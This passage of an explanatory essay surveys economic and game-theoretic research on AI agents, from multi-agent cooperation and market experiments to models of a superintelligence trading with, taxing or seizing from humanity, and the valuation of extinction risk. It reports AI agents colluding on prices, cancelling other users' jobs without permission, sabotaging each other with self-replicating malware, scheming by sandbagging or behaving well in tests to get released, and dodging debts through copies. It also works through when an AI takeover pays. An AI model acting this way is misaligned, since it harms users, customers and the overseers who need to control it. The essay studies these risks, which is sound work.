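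That reply doesn't work for another of their tests. They told the race to Qwen as several different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "Safe" and "Unsafe". When P stood for Safe, six stories led to different play from the plain version, by as much as 34 percentage points. When Q stood for Safe, none did, though the rules and payoffs were identical. Players can infer what to expect from each other from a name like "Wall Street Game", but not from a single letter. Qwen had failed a comprehension test on this version, though, so the result is better evidence of confusion than of unstable preferences.

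### Hundreds of agents

If people can choose their agents, they may copy whatever has worked for others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (first published in February 2026), using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies that were either selfish or good for the group, first in words and then as code. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games. 512 simulated users then repeatedly compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who had earned more.

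In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up badly off. Group size matters in the study's public goods game because each contribution doubles in value and is then shared equally. A player gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their disaster game and got a more hopeful result for large populations. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that paid least. At 90 percent risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of models picked at random. But when each game drew six players from a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid its fair share, at moderate and high risk. Within one group, whoever pays less always earns more than the others, even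 if the group fails. In a larger population, users can also see that other groups did better. A large population is therefore less of a problem than many agents sharing one resource.

### Markets that crash and markets that collude

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (May 2026) had language models run five firms that sold the same product for a simulated year. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Customers compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

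When each customer compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4 undercut each other until they went bankrupt. In the Gemini 3 Flash markets, the survivor then charged more than three times its unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. These results come from only three runs of each market.

The price war got worse when customers compared more prices, which economists usually think benefits customers. When customers compared all five firms, most of the firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even if every firm had instructions never to sell below cost. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because a profit-seeking firm has no reason to keep selling at a loss unless it expects to outlast its rivals.

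Agents can also go wrong by cooperating at customers' expense, like the airline cartel described earlier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board when they didn't. Training agents to cooperate in every such game could therefore make them better at fixing prices.

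Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. It replaced any false identity whose reputation fell too low. The researchers gave the agent this role, so the experiment doesn't show that models choose to commit fraud. Three false sellers took less than 5 percent of revenue, and nine took between 10 and 17 percent. The fraud did more damage to trade in general. Buyers became wary and made about 6 offers a round instead of 10, so honest sellers lost business too.

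More capable models weren't reliably better at keeping markets healthy, but training helped. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, in both markets. Its score for stability, honesty, survival and profit rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models and above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.60) and GPT-5.4 (0.38). The researchers tested it in the kinds of market they had trained it for, so it might do worse in others.

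### Harm without selfish aims

In some experiments, a group of agents does badly even though no agent gains at another's expense. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) describes an example in which nine agents each had a job to run on one of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw a record showing that A, which had been out of service, was working again. In all 24 runs in which the agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 and also had information that the recovery would last, all nine chose A, so three jobs failed and B went unused.

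Selfish players who reasoned about each other would have done better. If seven choose A and two choose B, each player at A has a six in seven chance of success, which would fall to two in three if it moved to B. The two at B are certain to succeed. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the players complete eight jobs, the most possible.

The problem was that identical agents with identical information made the same choice. Making them less selfish wouldn't have helped, because nine unselfish agents would still have needed a way to decide which of them should go to B. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and this increased the number of jobs completed with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

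Agents that serve different people face both conflict and poor organisation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios and up to five models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-max. In one setting, the users were researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30 percent.

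Much of the gap had little to do with greed, because agents often did nothing or acted before reading their messages. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In another setting, agents had to place a group order or booking that met one person's special request. The agent that placed it had almost always been sent the request but often had not yet read it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Claude Opus 5's failed cases, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent.

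Some behaviour looked selfish. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, perhaps because someone was setting priorities. Paliskara and colleagues got a similar improvement without the interference by adding a team leader. Teams of separate agents can also do better than a single agent. In a clinic booking patients, better instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent.

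Incompatible instructions can also cause conflict between agents that have no self-interested goals. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage one another, sometimes with self-replicating malware. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

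### What the critics and defenders can claim

These experiments support the critics' objection to assuming selfish players. Based on the points in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, all 25 models should have defected, but most cooperated much too often to fit that prediction. Assuming that AI agents are cooperative would have failed just as badly with GPT-5 Nano.

Defenders can account for some of the cooperation by changing the payoffs. Affonso's points match the dollar payoffs in the earlier example, in which players who care enough about each other cooperate whatever the other does. Such concern could explain why a model cooperates in the last round. It can't explain why a model pays to prevent a disaster that has no chance of happening, because that helps nobody. A modeller could assume that the agent likes paying for its own sake, but Hodgson complained about adding this kind of motive after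 the fact.

The theory is more useful here as a standard of comparison. Comparing the agents' play with it showed that some of the cooperation was wasted, and that the agents crowding one server weren't serving even their own interests. But to predict what a particular agent will do, a modeller also needs to observe that agent with its actual instructions and the kinds of partners it will meet, and to check again when the developer releases a new version.

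## Trade, contracts and market rules as restraints on AI

People can trade without caring about each other. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner because it pays them to, not out of kindness. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* uses a classroom exercise to show how little we can rely on kindness between strangers. Students imagine hearing that an earthquake has killed 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country, then accidentally cutting off the tip of a finger. They admit that they would tell their mothers about the finger, not the earthquake. Yet people in unfamiliar countries grow our food and make our clothes because they earn a living that way.

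A baker can serve us without loving us, and a powerful AI system with alien aims might likewise find it worthwhile to trade with us. People could then be fairly safe even if developers failed to give the system the right goals.

### Thompson's model of trade and theft

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but these numbers fit his ranking.

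| What happens | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 5 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 8 | −6 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −10 | −4 |

The AI moves first, so it must predict how people would respond to a theft. They would lose 4 by punishing it and 6 by doing nothing, so they would punish it. The AI therefore buys the zinc, which gives it 5, instead of stealing it and getting −10. If people lost 7 by punishing it, they would do nothing and the AI would steal. Its choice depends on whether the threat of punishment is credible, and would be the same if it wanted something else, such as staples.

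Thompson then makes the AI too strong for any government to punish, and looks for other reasons why it might hold back.

Several equally strong AIs might each control their own area, with people able to move between areas. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul once, but people then move some of their production to a rival. If it takes only part of what they make, they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which the AIs compete by stealing less.

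If a single AI rules everyone, people can't leave, but they have little reason to work if it takes everything they produce. The AI would then find much less to take the next year, while taking a moderate share, like a tax, would leave people with a reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a secure dictator may do less damage than a roving bandit.

The condition for restraint is the same in both cases. Suppose the AI can take *T* every year, or seize *S* at once and get only *s* in each later year. Its discount factor, *δ*, measures how much it values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Restraint is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and seizure is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*), so restraint is at least as good when

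*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

For example, suppose the AI can take 30 a year from human output, or seize 200 at once and get nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, sparing people is worth 30/0.1, or 300, so it spares them. With a discount factor of 0.8, sparing them is worth 150, so it seizes everything. The two options are equally good at a discount factor of 0.85.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But such an AI would still have a discount factor of at most 0.8 if it saw a one in five chance each year of losing its position to a rival or a newer model, and in this example it would then seize everything while it could.

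A patient AI might limit its own power. Suppose people produce only 50 units if they expect the AI to take 60 percent of their output, but 120 if they expect it to take 30 percent. The AI gets 30 units at the higher rate and 36 at the lower one, so it gains by committing to the lower rate, provided people believe the commitment.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in what people produce later. People can protect themselves by making only what they need to live on, so that there is no zinc to steal. If the AI wants zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 7. It will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.7. Thompson adapted this idea from economist Peter Leeson's research on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits in the late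 precolonial period.

The strategy fails if the AI can make people work by threatening them. In this version of the model, the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, which is a strange limit to place on a system that no government can resist.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. People can't credibly punish the AI.
2. People can't escape to a rival.
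3. The AI is impatient.

But not all the outcomes he counts as better than the worst are good. He accepts that a patient AI might keep people as slaves, and argues that it would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output. Many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

### When people's work loses its value

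In the example, the AI got nothing after it had seized everything. Suppose instead that it could use the seized land and energy to run machines that earned it 40 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizure would bring 200 at once and later income worth 360, for a total of 560. Sparing people would still be worth 300. Seizure would be better for the AI however patient it was, because it would bring in more in the first year and in every later year.

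| What the AI can earn each year without people | Lowest discount factor at which it spares them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 30 or more | None |

Thompson excludes the last row by assuming that *T* is always greater than *s*. If human output isn't worth keeping, the worst outcome can therefore happen without his third condition.

He defends the assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Likewise, an AI that is better than people at everything might leave mundane work to them and save its computing power for harder problems.

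Comparative advantage is a good reason for an AI to divide work with people who are there anyway, but it doesn't account for the resources those people use. If a village can pay the AI 30 a year and machines on the same land would earn it 40, an AI that can take the land does better without the village. Even if nobody steals, comparative advantage guarantees only that employing people is profitable at some wage, which may be too low to live on.

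A more patient AI can also be more dangerous to people. Suppose the machines take so long to build that the AI earns nothing until the twentieth year after a seizure, and 40 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizure is worth about 249 and sparing people is worth 300, so the AI spares them. With a discount factor of 0.99, seizure is worth about 3,470 and sparing people is worth 3,000, so the AI seizes. Either AI could do better still by taking 30 a year while it built the machines and seizing everything once they were ready.

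*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on a forum about AI, makes a similar argument about human owners. Industrial machines multiplied what each worker could produce but produced nothing without workers, so factory owners needed workers as well as customers. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, a group of perhaps 10,000 owners could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be useless because nobody would want the labour, and revolts would fail because robot soldiers would not change sides.

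The AI in this story does exactly what its owners want, so solving the alignment problem would not help. The essay also considers Sam Altman's proposal to tax capital and give everyone an income from the revenue, but argues that this would depend on the owners' benevolence, since they would no longer need anything from everyone else in return.

People who don't own AI could go on trading with each other if they kept enough land, energy and materials, but the owners of AI might take these or outbid them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which people lose everything through ordinary market prices. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell which they are. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants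 take over, AI produces only more AI, and people consume nothing.

*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests several ways to preserve people's bargaining power, such as not building capable robots, or requiring people to direct whatever AI does. The most unusual is to give everyone a piece of a cryptographic key that the machines would need before obeying an order. No single person should be able to halt the country, but thousands or millions acting together should have real power. The threat to stop the machines would replace the threat of a strike. The author doubts that any of these ideas is fully satisfactory, and worries that something like the shared key would work only within one country.

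Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to arrange this. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a bakery's noise costs its neighbours $1,000 and quieter equipment costs $100, the neighbours and the bakery can both gain from a deal.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* explains why such deals get harder as a problem grows. A bakery can negotiate with a few neighbours, but not with everyone in a city who breathes its smoke. City governments have handled smoke fairly well. Pollution that affects the whole world requires agreement between governments, and politicians have less reason to act if the harm will come long after they leave office. AI risk has all these difficulties, and people also disagree about whether the danger exists. A reader commented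 on the essay that bargaining also requires secure property rights, which an AI takeover could destroy along with the governments that enforce them.

People may also have nothing to offer that a self-sufficient AI wants. A greater danger would make them willing to give up more, but it wouldn't change what they have. If they did have something the AI wanted, an AI strong enough to take it would have no reason to wait for an offer.

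### Property and contract rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider an AI system with its own goals that could disable humanity by striking first, but that people could shut down or retrain if they struck first. They want laws, introduced before AI becomes that powerful, that give people and AI reason to expect cooperation from each other. They give the following payoffs for this scenario, with people's first.

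| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack AI | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack. They argue that a law against needlessly harming AI systems would have little effect, because it would give neither side much to lose by attacking. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small exchanges, and each would lose its future gains from trade if it attacked.

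Suppose trade is worth 250 a year to each side and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Trade then adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, raising it to 5,500. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, so the game is now a stag hunt. Mutual peace is an equilibrium, but each side must be more than two thirds sure that the other will keep the peace for peace to be its better choice. If trade were worth less than 200 a year, attacking would still be the dominant strategy.

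The legal rights matter because an AI system can't currently enforce payment for its work or keep the money. Its owner can trade on its behalf, but then the owner, not the AI, loses when trade stops. The proposal also assumes that the AI wants something money can buy, which is plausible because resources are useful for many goals.

The most serious objection is that trade may not stay valuable. If machines become able to do whatever people offer to do, the 250 could fall below 200, and both sides would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. By then the AI might be much stronger, because it would have been free to save and invest its earnings. The economist Robin Hanson points out that AI systems that save could eventually control most of the world's capital. Rights that help keep the peace early on could therefore leave people weaker later.

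The model also treats humanity as one player, but an AI that trusted most people would still have to worry that its developer might retrain it, so the law would have to restrain the developer as well. Courts would also have to be able to enforce judgments against AI systems that broke their contracts, which again raises Thompson's question of whether people can credibly punish an AI.

Software may make some promises easier to trust. Hadfield and Koh cite work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's code. Such a program might cooperate only with an identical program and defect against any other. Two copies would cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and neither player could gain by switching programs, because the other player's program would detect the change and defect.

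How people could use this method is less clear. We can't show anyone our own code, and nobody can tell what a language model will do by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters. The method may be most useful to AI systems making deals with each other, including deals that harm us.

### Whether AI is like an employee

In the models so far, the AI has been an independent power. Most AI systems today work for someone, so economists can also compare them with employees. An employer usually can't see everything an employee does, and the two may want different things. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent.

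*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 worth of gold two times out of three, while one who slacks off finds that much one time in three. The rest of the time, either miner finds $500 worth. The owner can see the gold but not the effort. With no bonus, the miner slacks off and the mine yields $1,000 on average.

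Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $30. A $90 bonus for a good find is just enough to make it worthwhile, because working hard raises the chance of getting the bonus from one third to two thirds. The mine then yields $1,500 on average, and the owner keeps $1,440 after paying an average of $60 in bonuses. An owner who could see the effort would pay $30 for it and keep $1,470. The miner gets the $30 difference, which is called an agency rent.

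Hanson thinks results like this should reassure people who worry about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how people might lose control gradually. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems become very good at meeting targets that are easy to measure. An automated police force, for instance, might reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Some systems might also begin to seek influence for its own sake, until people could no longer change the direction of society.

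According to Hanson, this would require agency losses far greater than anything in the economics literature. If AI helps us do twice as much and we also lose twice as much to agency problems, we are still better off. Economists' models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet the losses are usually modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom would be worse off with more capable helpers.

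Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the principal-agent literature and consulted several economists who work on it. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In the usual model, the principal is also very clever. For example, a mine owner can't see what a miner does but knows everything the miner could do.

Assuming that the principal knows every option open to the agent is a large assumption when the agent is a superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The danger comes from an option that the people giving the order had not thought of. We can't use a model in which the principal knows every option to estimate how likely such an outcome is.

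Carlier and Davidson also point out that agency rents measure only what an agent gains from the job. If the miner uses the bonus to buy a gun and shoots the owner, the model doesn't include the owner's loss. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate until they had more influence than people. Most of the models assume courts will enforce contracts.

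Edward V of England, who became king at twelve in 1483, is a less comforting example of a young monarch. His uncle Richard, a capable administrator and soldier, governed on his behalf, but took the throne within three months and had Edward confined in the Tower of London, where the boy disappeared. This case shows that a model of bonuses and effort leaves out the possibility that a helper takes power, though one case doesn't show that young monarchs usually do worse with capable helpers.

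Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that real employers often fail to foresee what their employees might do, so a literature about real employment should already reflect this. He reasonably asks those who think AI is different to build a model that shows why. But his own list of things that make agency problems worse includes hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one AI model might coordinate much more easily than a monarch's ministers, so the existing theory already gives some reason to worry.

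Carlier and Davidson still thought new versions of the models might help estimate how much AI systems could gain for themselves. Rauba and colleagues go further and want researchers to apply the theory to multi-agent systems, in which one AI system gives tasks to others and combines their results. The supervising system can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and checking all of it could take longer than doing the work.

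Economists distinguish two problems that hidden information can cause. In moral hazard, an agent secretly does something the principal wouldn't want, like the miner who slacks off. In adverse selection, an agent hides what kind of agent it is before the principal hires it, as the seller of a bad used car hides its faults. Rauba and colleagues apply both to scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the principal's. An AI system that sabotages its work is an example of moral hazard, and one that behaves well in tests to get released is an example of adverse selection.

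The comparison suggests that a useful safety test would be harder for a scheming AI to pass than for an honest one. Suppose a warranty costs the seller of a good car $100 on average and the seller of a bad car $1,500. If buyers will pay $1,000 extra for a car with a warranty, only sellers of good cars will offer one. Buyers can then use the warranty to identify good cars, because it costs sellers of bad cars more. If a scheming AI can pass a safety test as easily as an honest one, repeating the test won't help the developer tell them apart.

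Rewards are harder to carry over from people to AI. The mine owner knows that the miner wants money, but a developer may not know what an AI system wants. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract that can't cover every situation, so the system may learn to pursue something its designers didn't intend. Developers can retrain the system, a power that employers don't have over workers. Rauba and colleagues doubt that retraining will be enough, because training has not prevented AI systems from developing goals of their own.

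### Designing markets for AI agents

A market designer can sometimes improve traders' behaviour without knowing what they want, by changing which behaviour is profitable. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, use the example of stock exchanges. Many exchanges process orders as they arrive and give priority to the earlier of two orders at the same price. Suppose someone has offered to sell a share for $10 when news makes it worth $10.05. The first trader to reach the exchange makes five cents, even if others are only a millionth of a second behind. So traders spend money on being slightly faster, which does little for anyone else.

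Under an alternative called frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Being a millionth of a second faster then rarely helps, so traders who want the share have to offer a better price. The traders are still selfish, but their competition now benefits the seller. The disadvantage is that prices no longer adjust continuously.

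Inverso and colleagues argue that this matters more when the traders are AI systems that learn what a market rewards. If speed or manipulation is profitable, these systems may learn to use it, even if their developers have tried to align them. Inverso and colleagues want designers to write market rules in formal mathematics so that they can prove, for example, that the market never leaves a possible trade uncompleted. Such proofs would cover what the exchange does, but not everything that traders might do in response. AI agents could still collude on prices, as Anthropic's agents did in a simulated market.

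In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how to design an economy in which AI agents trade with each other. They call it a sandbox economy and ask how easily events inside it should be able to affect the human economy, which they call its permeability. In 2010, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in roughly 15 minutes. If AI agents traded in their own currency and people controlled its exchange for ordinary money, a similar crash among them might do less damage.

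A completely sealed economy would be useless, because the agents are supposed to do things for people. Permeability is also hard to control, since it depends on what thousands of companies and users choose to do. Tomašev and colleagues expect a very permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless governments and companies act together to prevent it.

They also suggest giving every user the same amount of the agents' currency, based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Suppose two people's AI assistants are trying to book the same holiday apartment. One could let the other have it in return for payment, then spend the money on something that matters more to its user. The result would be fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody preferred another person's purchases and remaining money to their own.

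Equal budgets would give people something to trade with even if nobody needed their work, which is what they lack in *The benevolence of the butcher*. But the owners of AI would have to accept the currency, and once they no longer needed other people, only a government could make them accept it. Equal budgets might also produce unequal results. Tomašev and colleagues note that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and that people who don't use an assistant could be left out.

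### Identity, debts and copies

Markets depend on legal identity. A lender needs to know who the borrower is, and a court needs to be able to find them. Hadfield and Koh trace legal identity back to ancient states such as Qin, which made people take surnames so that it could tax and conscript them. Companies today must register before they can use the courts. AI agents have no comparable system, so someone who makes a deal with one may not know whom to sue.

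One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever the agent does. But courts rarely hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. A user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will try. New laws could extend the user's responsibility, though this would make people more reluctant to use agents.

Alternatively, an agent could be legally responsible for itself, as a corporation is. It would then need property that a court could seize. Suppose an agent owns $10,000 and can make $50,000 by breaking a contract. If it can hide the profit, the most it can lose is $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit won't deter it. The law would therefore need to require agents to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm they could do. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has the same weakness if AI systems can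 own property but keep it out of reach of the courts.

An agent may also deal honestly to protect its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital certificates that a marketplace could give to agents that had completed their deals honestly. Other agents could verify the certificates before trading, and regulators could revoke them. An agent with plenty of future business would then lose more by cheating than it gained. This would restore the credible punishment that Thompson removed in his model.

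Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach on an agent's record should exclude it forever, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. In one model they cite, cooperation always breaks down when long-lived agents can manipulate their records.

Human supervisors would also be too slow to follow every transaction. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated monitors flag suspicious activity and that other automated systems freeze accounts and collect evidence, leaving human experts to decide only the most difficult or important cases. They also suggest holding a group of agents responsible for harm its members cause together, much as the law treats a corporation.

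All these arrangements assume that we can count agents, which is difficult when an agent can copy itself. If every agent received 100 credits, a user who made nine copies of an agent would have 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different human being.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, compare three legal meanings that the same act of copying could have:

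- The copy is a new business. It owns its skills, takes on its own jobs and keeps the pay.
- The copy is extra capacity. The owner of the original licenses the skill and receives the pay, and a temporary program with no account does each job and disappears.
- The copy is a successor. It takes on the original's standing commitments but not its money, and all members of the family share the duty to do a job. Whoever does it gets the pay.

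Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three systems with 16 original agents, 16 copies, eight customers and 64 route-planning jobs. The agents did exactly the same work at the same times under each system. But the first and third systems had 40 economic participants, while the second had 24 because its copies didn't count as participants. Every job succeeded, so the question of who pays when a copy fails never arose. Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency or incentives.

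If the law treats an AI agent's copy as a new business, an agent that owes $1 million could transfer its money and customers to the copy and leave the original with the debt. Human business owners try similar transfers with new companies, and courts can sometimes reverse them, but an AI agent might make a thousand copies in an afternoon. Making the original and all its copies liable for one another's debts would prevent this, but it would also make a careful copy pay for the mistakes of a reckless one, perhaps one working for someone else in another country.

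Any law about copies needs someone to enforce it. A court can seize an agent's money only if the bank obeys the court, and revoking an agent's certificate punishes it only if other agents refuse to trade without one. People must also be willing to bear the cost of enforcement, as in Thompson's original game. If shutting down a fraudulent network of agents would prevent $1 billion in losses but interrupt hospitals and payment systems at a cost of $5 billion, a government will probably leave it running. The government would need another way to run those services before the fraud began to make its threat of a shutdown credible.

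## Summing benefits and catastrophes: the limits of utilitarian accounting for AI

A government that weighs $1 billion of fraud against $5 billion of disruption is comparing two sums of money. Decisions about advanced AI may involve weighing higher incomes and longer lives against a chance that everyone dies. To add these up, economists need to know how much better life gets as people grow richer, and how much it is worth to be alive at all.

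### Pricing a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth that AI might bring. His utility-of-consumption curve shows a person's yearly utility at each level of consumption. Utility here means welfare that we can add up across people, a much stronger notion than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He derives the utility of a year of life today from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of preventing a death. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. If today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life is worth about 6 units.

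It is harder to know how the curve continues. If it is logarithmic, utility is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Economists also often use the curve 7 − 1/*c*, on which each doubling adds half as much as the one before and utility never reaches 7.

Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold but might kill everyone first. The expected utility of going ahead is the new utility multiplied by the chance of survival, while the utility of staying put is 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/(new utility). On the logarithmic curve, the new utility is 8.3, so society should accept a risk of up to about 28 percent. On the curve that levels off, the new utility is 6.9, so the limit is about 13 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise that second limit only to about 14 percent, because utility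 on that curve cannot exceed 7.

Economists measure how sharply a utility curve bends by its coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithmic curve and 2 for 7 − 1/*c*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats 1.5 as empirically reasonable. The table also includes a curve with that coefficient.

| Coefficient | Utility | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
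|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 28% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1.5 | 8 − 2/√*c* | 19% | 25% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 13% | 14% |

No society has been ten times as rich as the United States is today, so economists have to extend a utility curve that they fitted to choices at ordinary incomes.

The curve matters even more if society can decide how long to keep using a dangerous AI. In one of Jones's models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. At first, a life is worth six times annual consumption, so the expected loss from an extra year of AI is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so society goes ahead. As people grow richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and society should stop when the expected loss reaches 10 percent. With the logarithmic curve, that takes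 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk is one in three. With the curve that levels off, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and society should not use the AI at all on either curve. Jones describes his annual risks as "completely made up".

People also give up less by refusing the gamble if the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With the discounting and death rates that Jones assumes, the highest risk they would accept for infinite consumption on the 7 − 1/*c* curve then falls by half, to about 7 percent.

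### Counting longer lives

Jones found that longer lives could justify much larger risks, even if the utility of consumption levels off. If AI brings 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction is about 5 percent. If it also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent. This is because extra consumption adds less and less to an already comfortable life, while extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

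In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect about 1,400. Launching it would then increase life expectancy at any extinction risk below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three.

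Most of the paper is about when to launch. A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. At a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent. The chance of success then rises from 80 to 85 percent, a relative gain of about 6 percent, which exceeds the death rate. If the delay would cut the risk only from 4 to 3 percent, the gain is about 1 percent, and it is better to launch. Launching early is therefore favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy in Bostrom's models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

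Assuming a constant death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile even in the year that cuts the risk from 4 to 3 percent.

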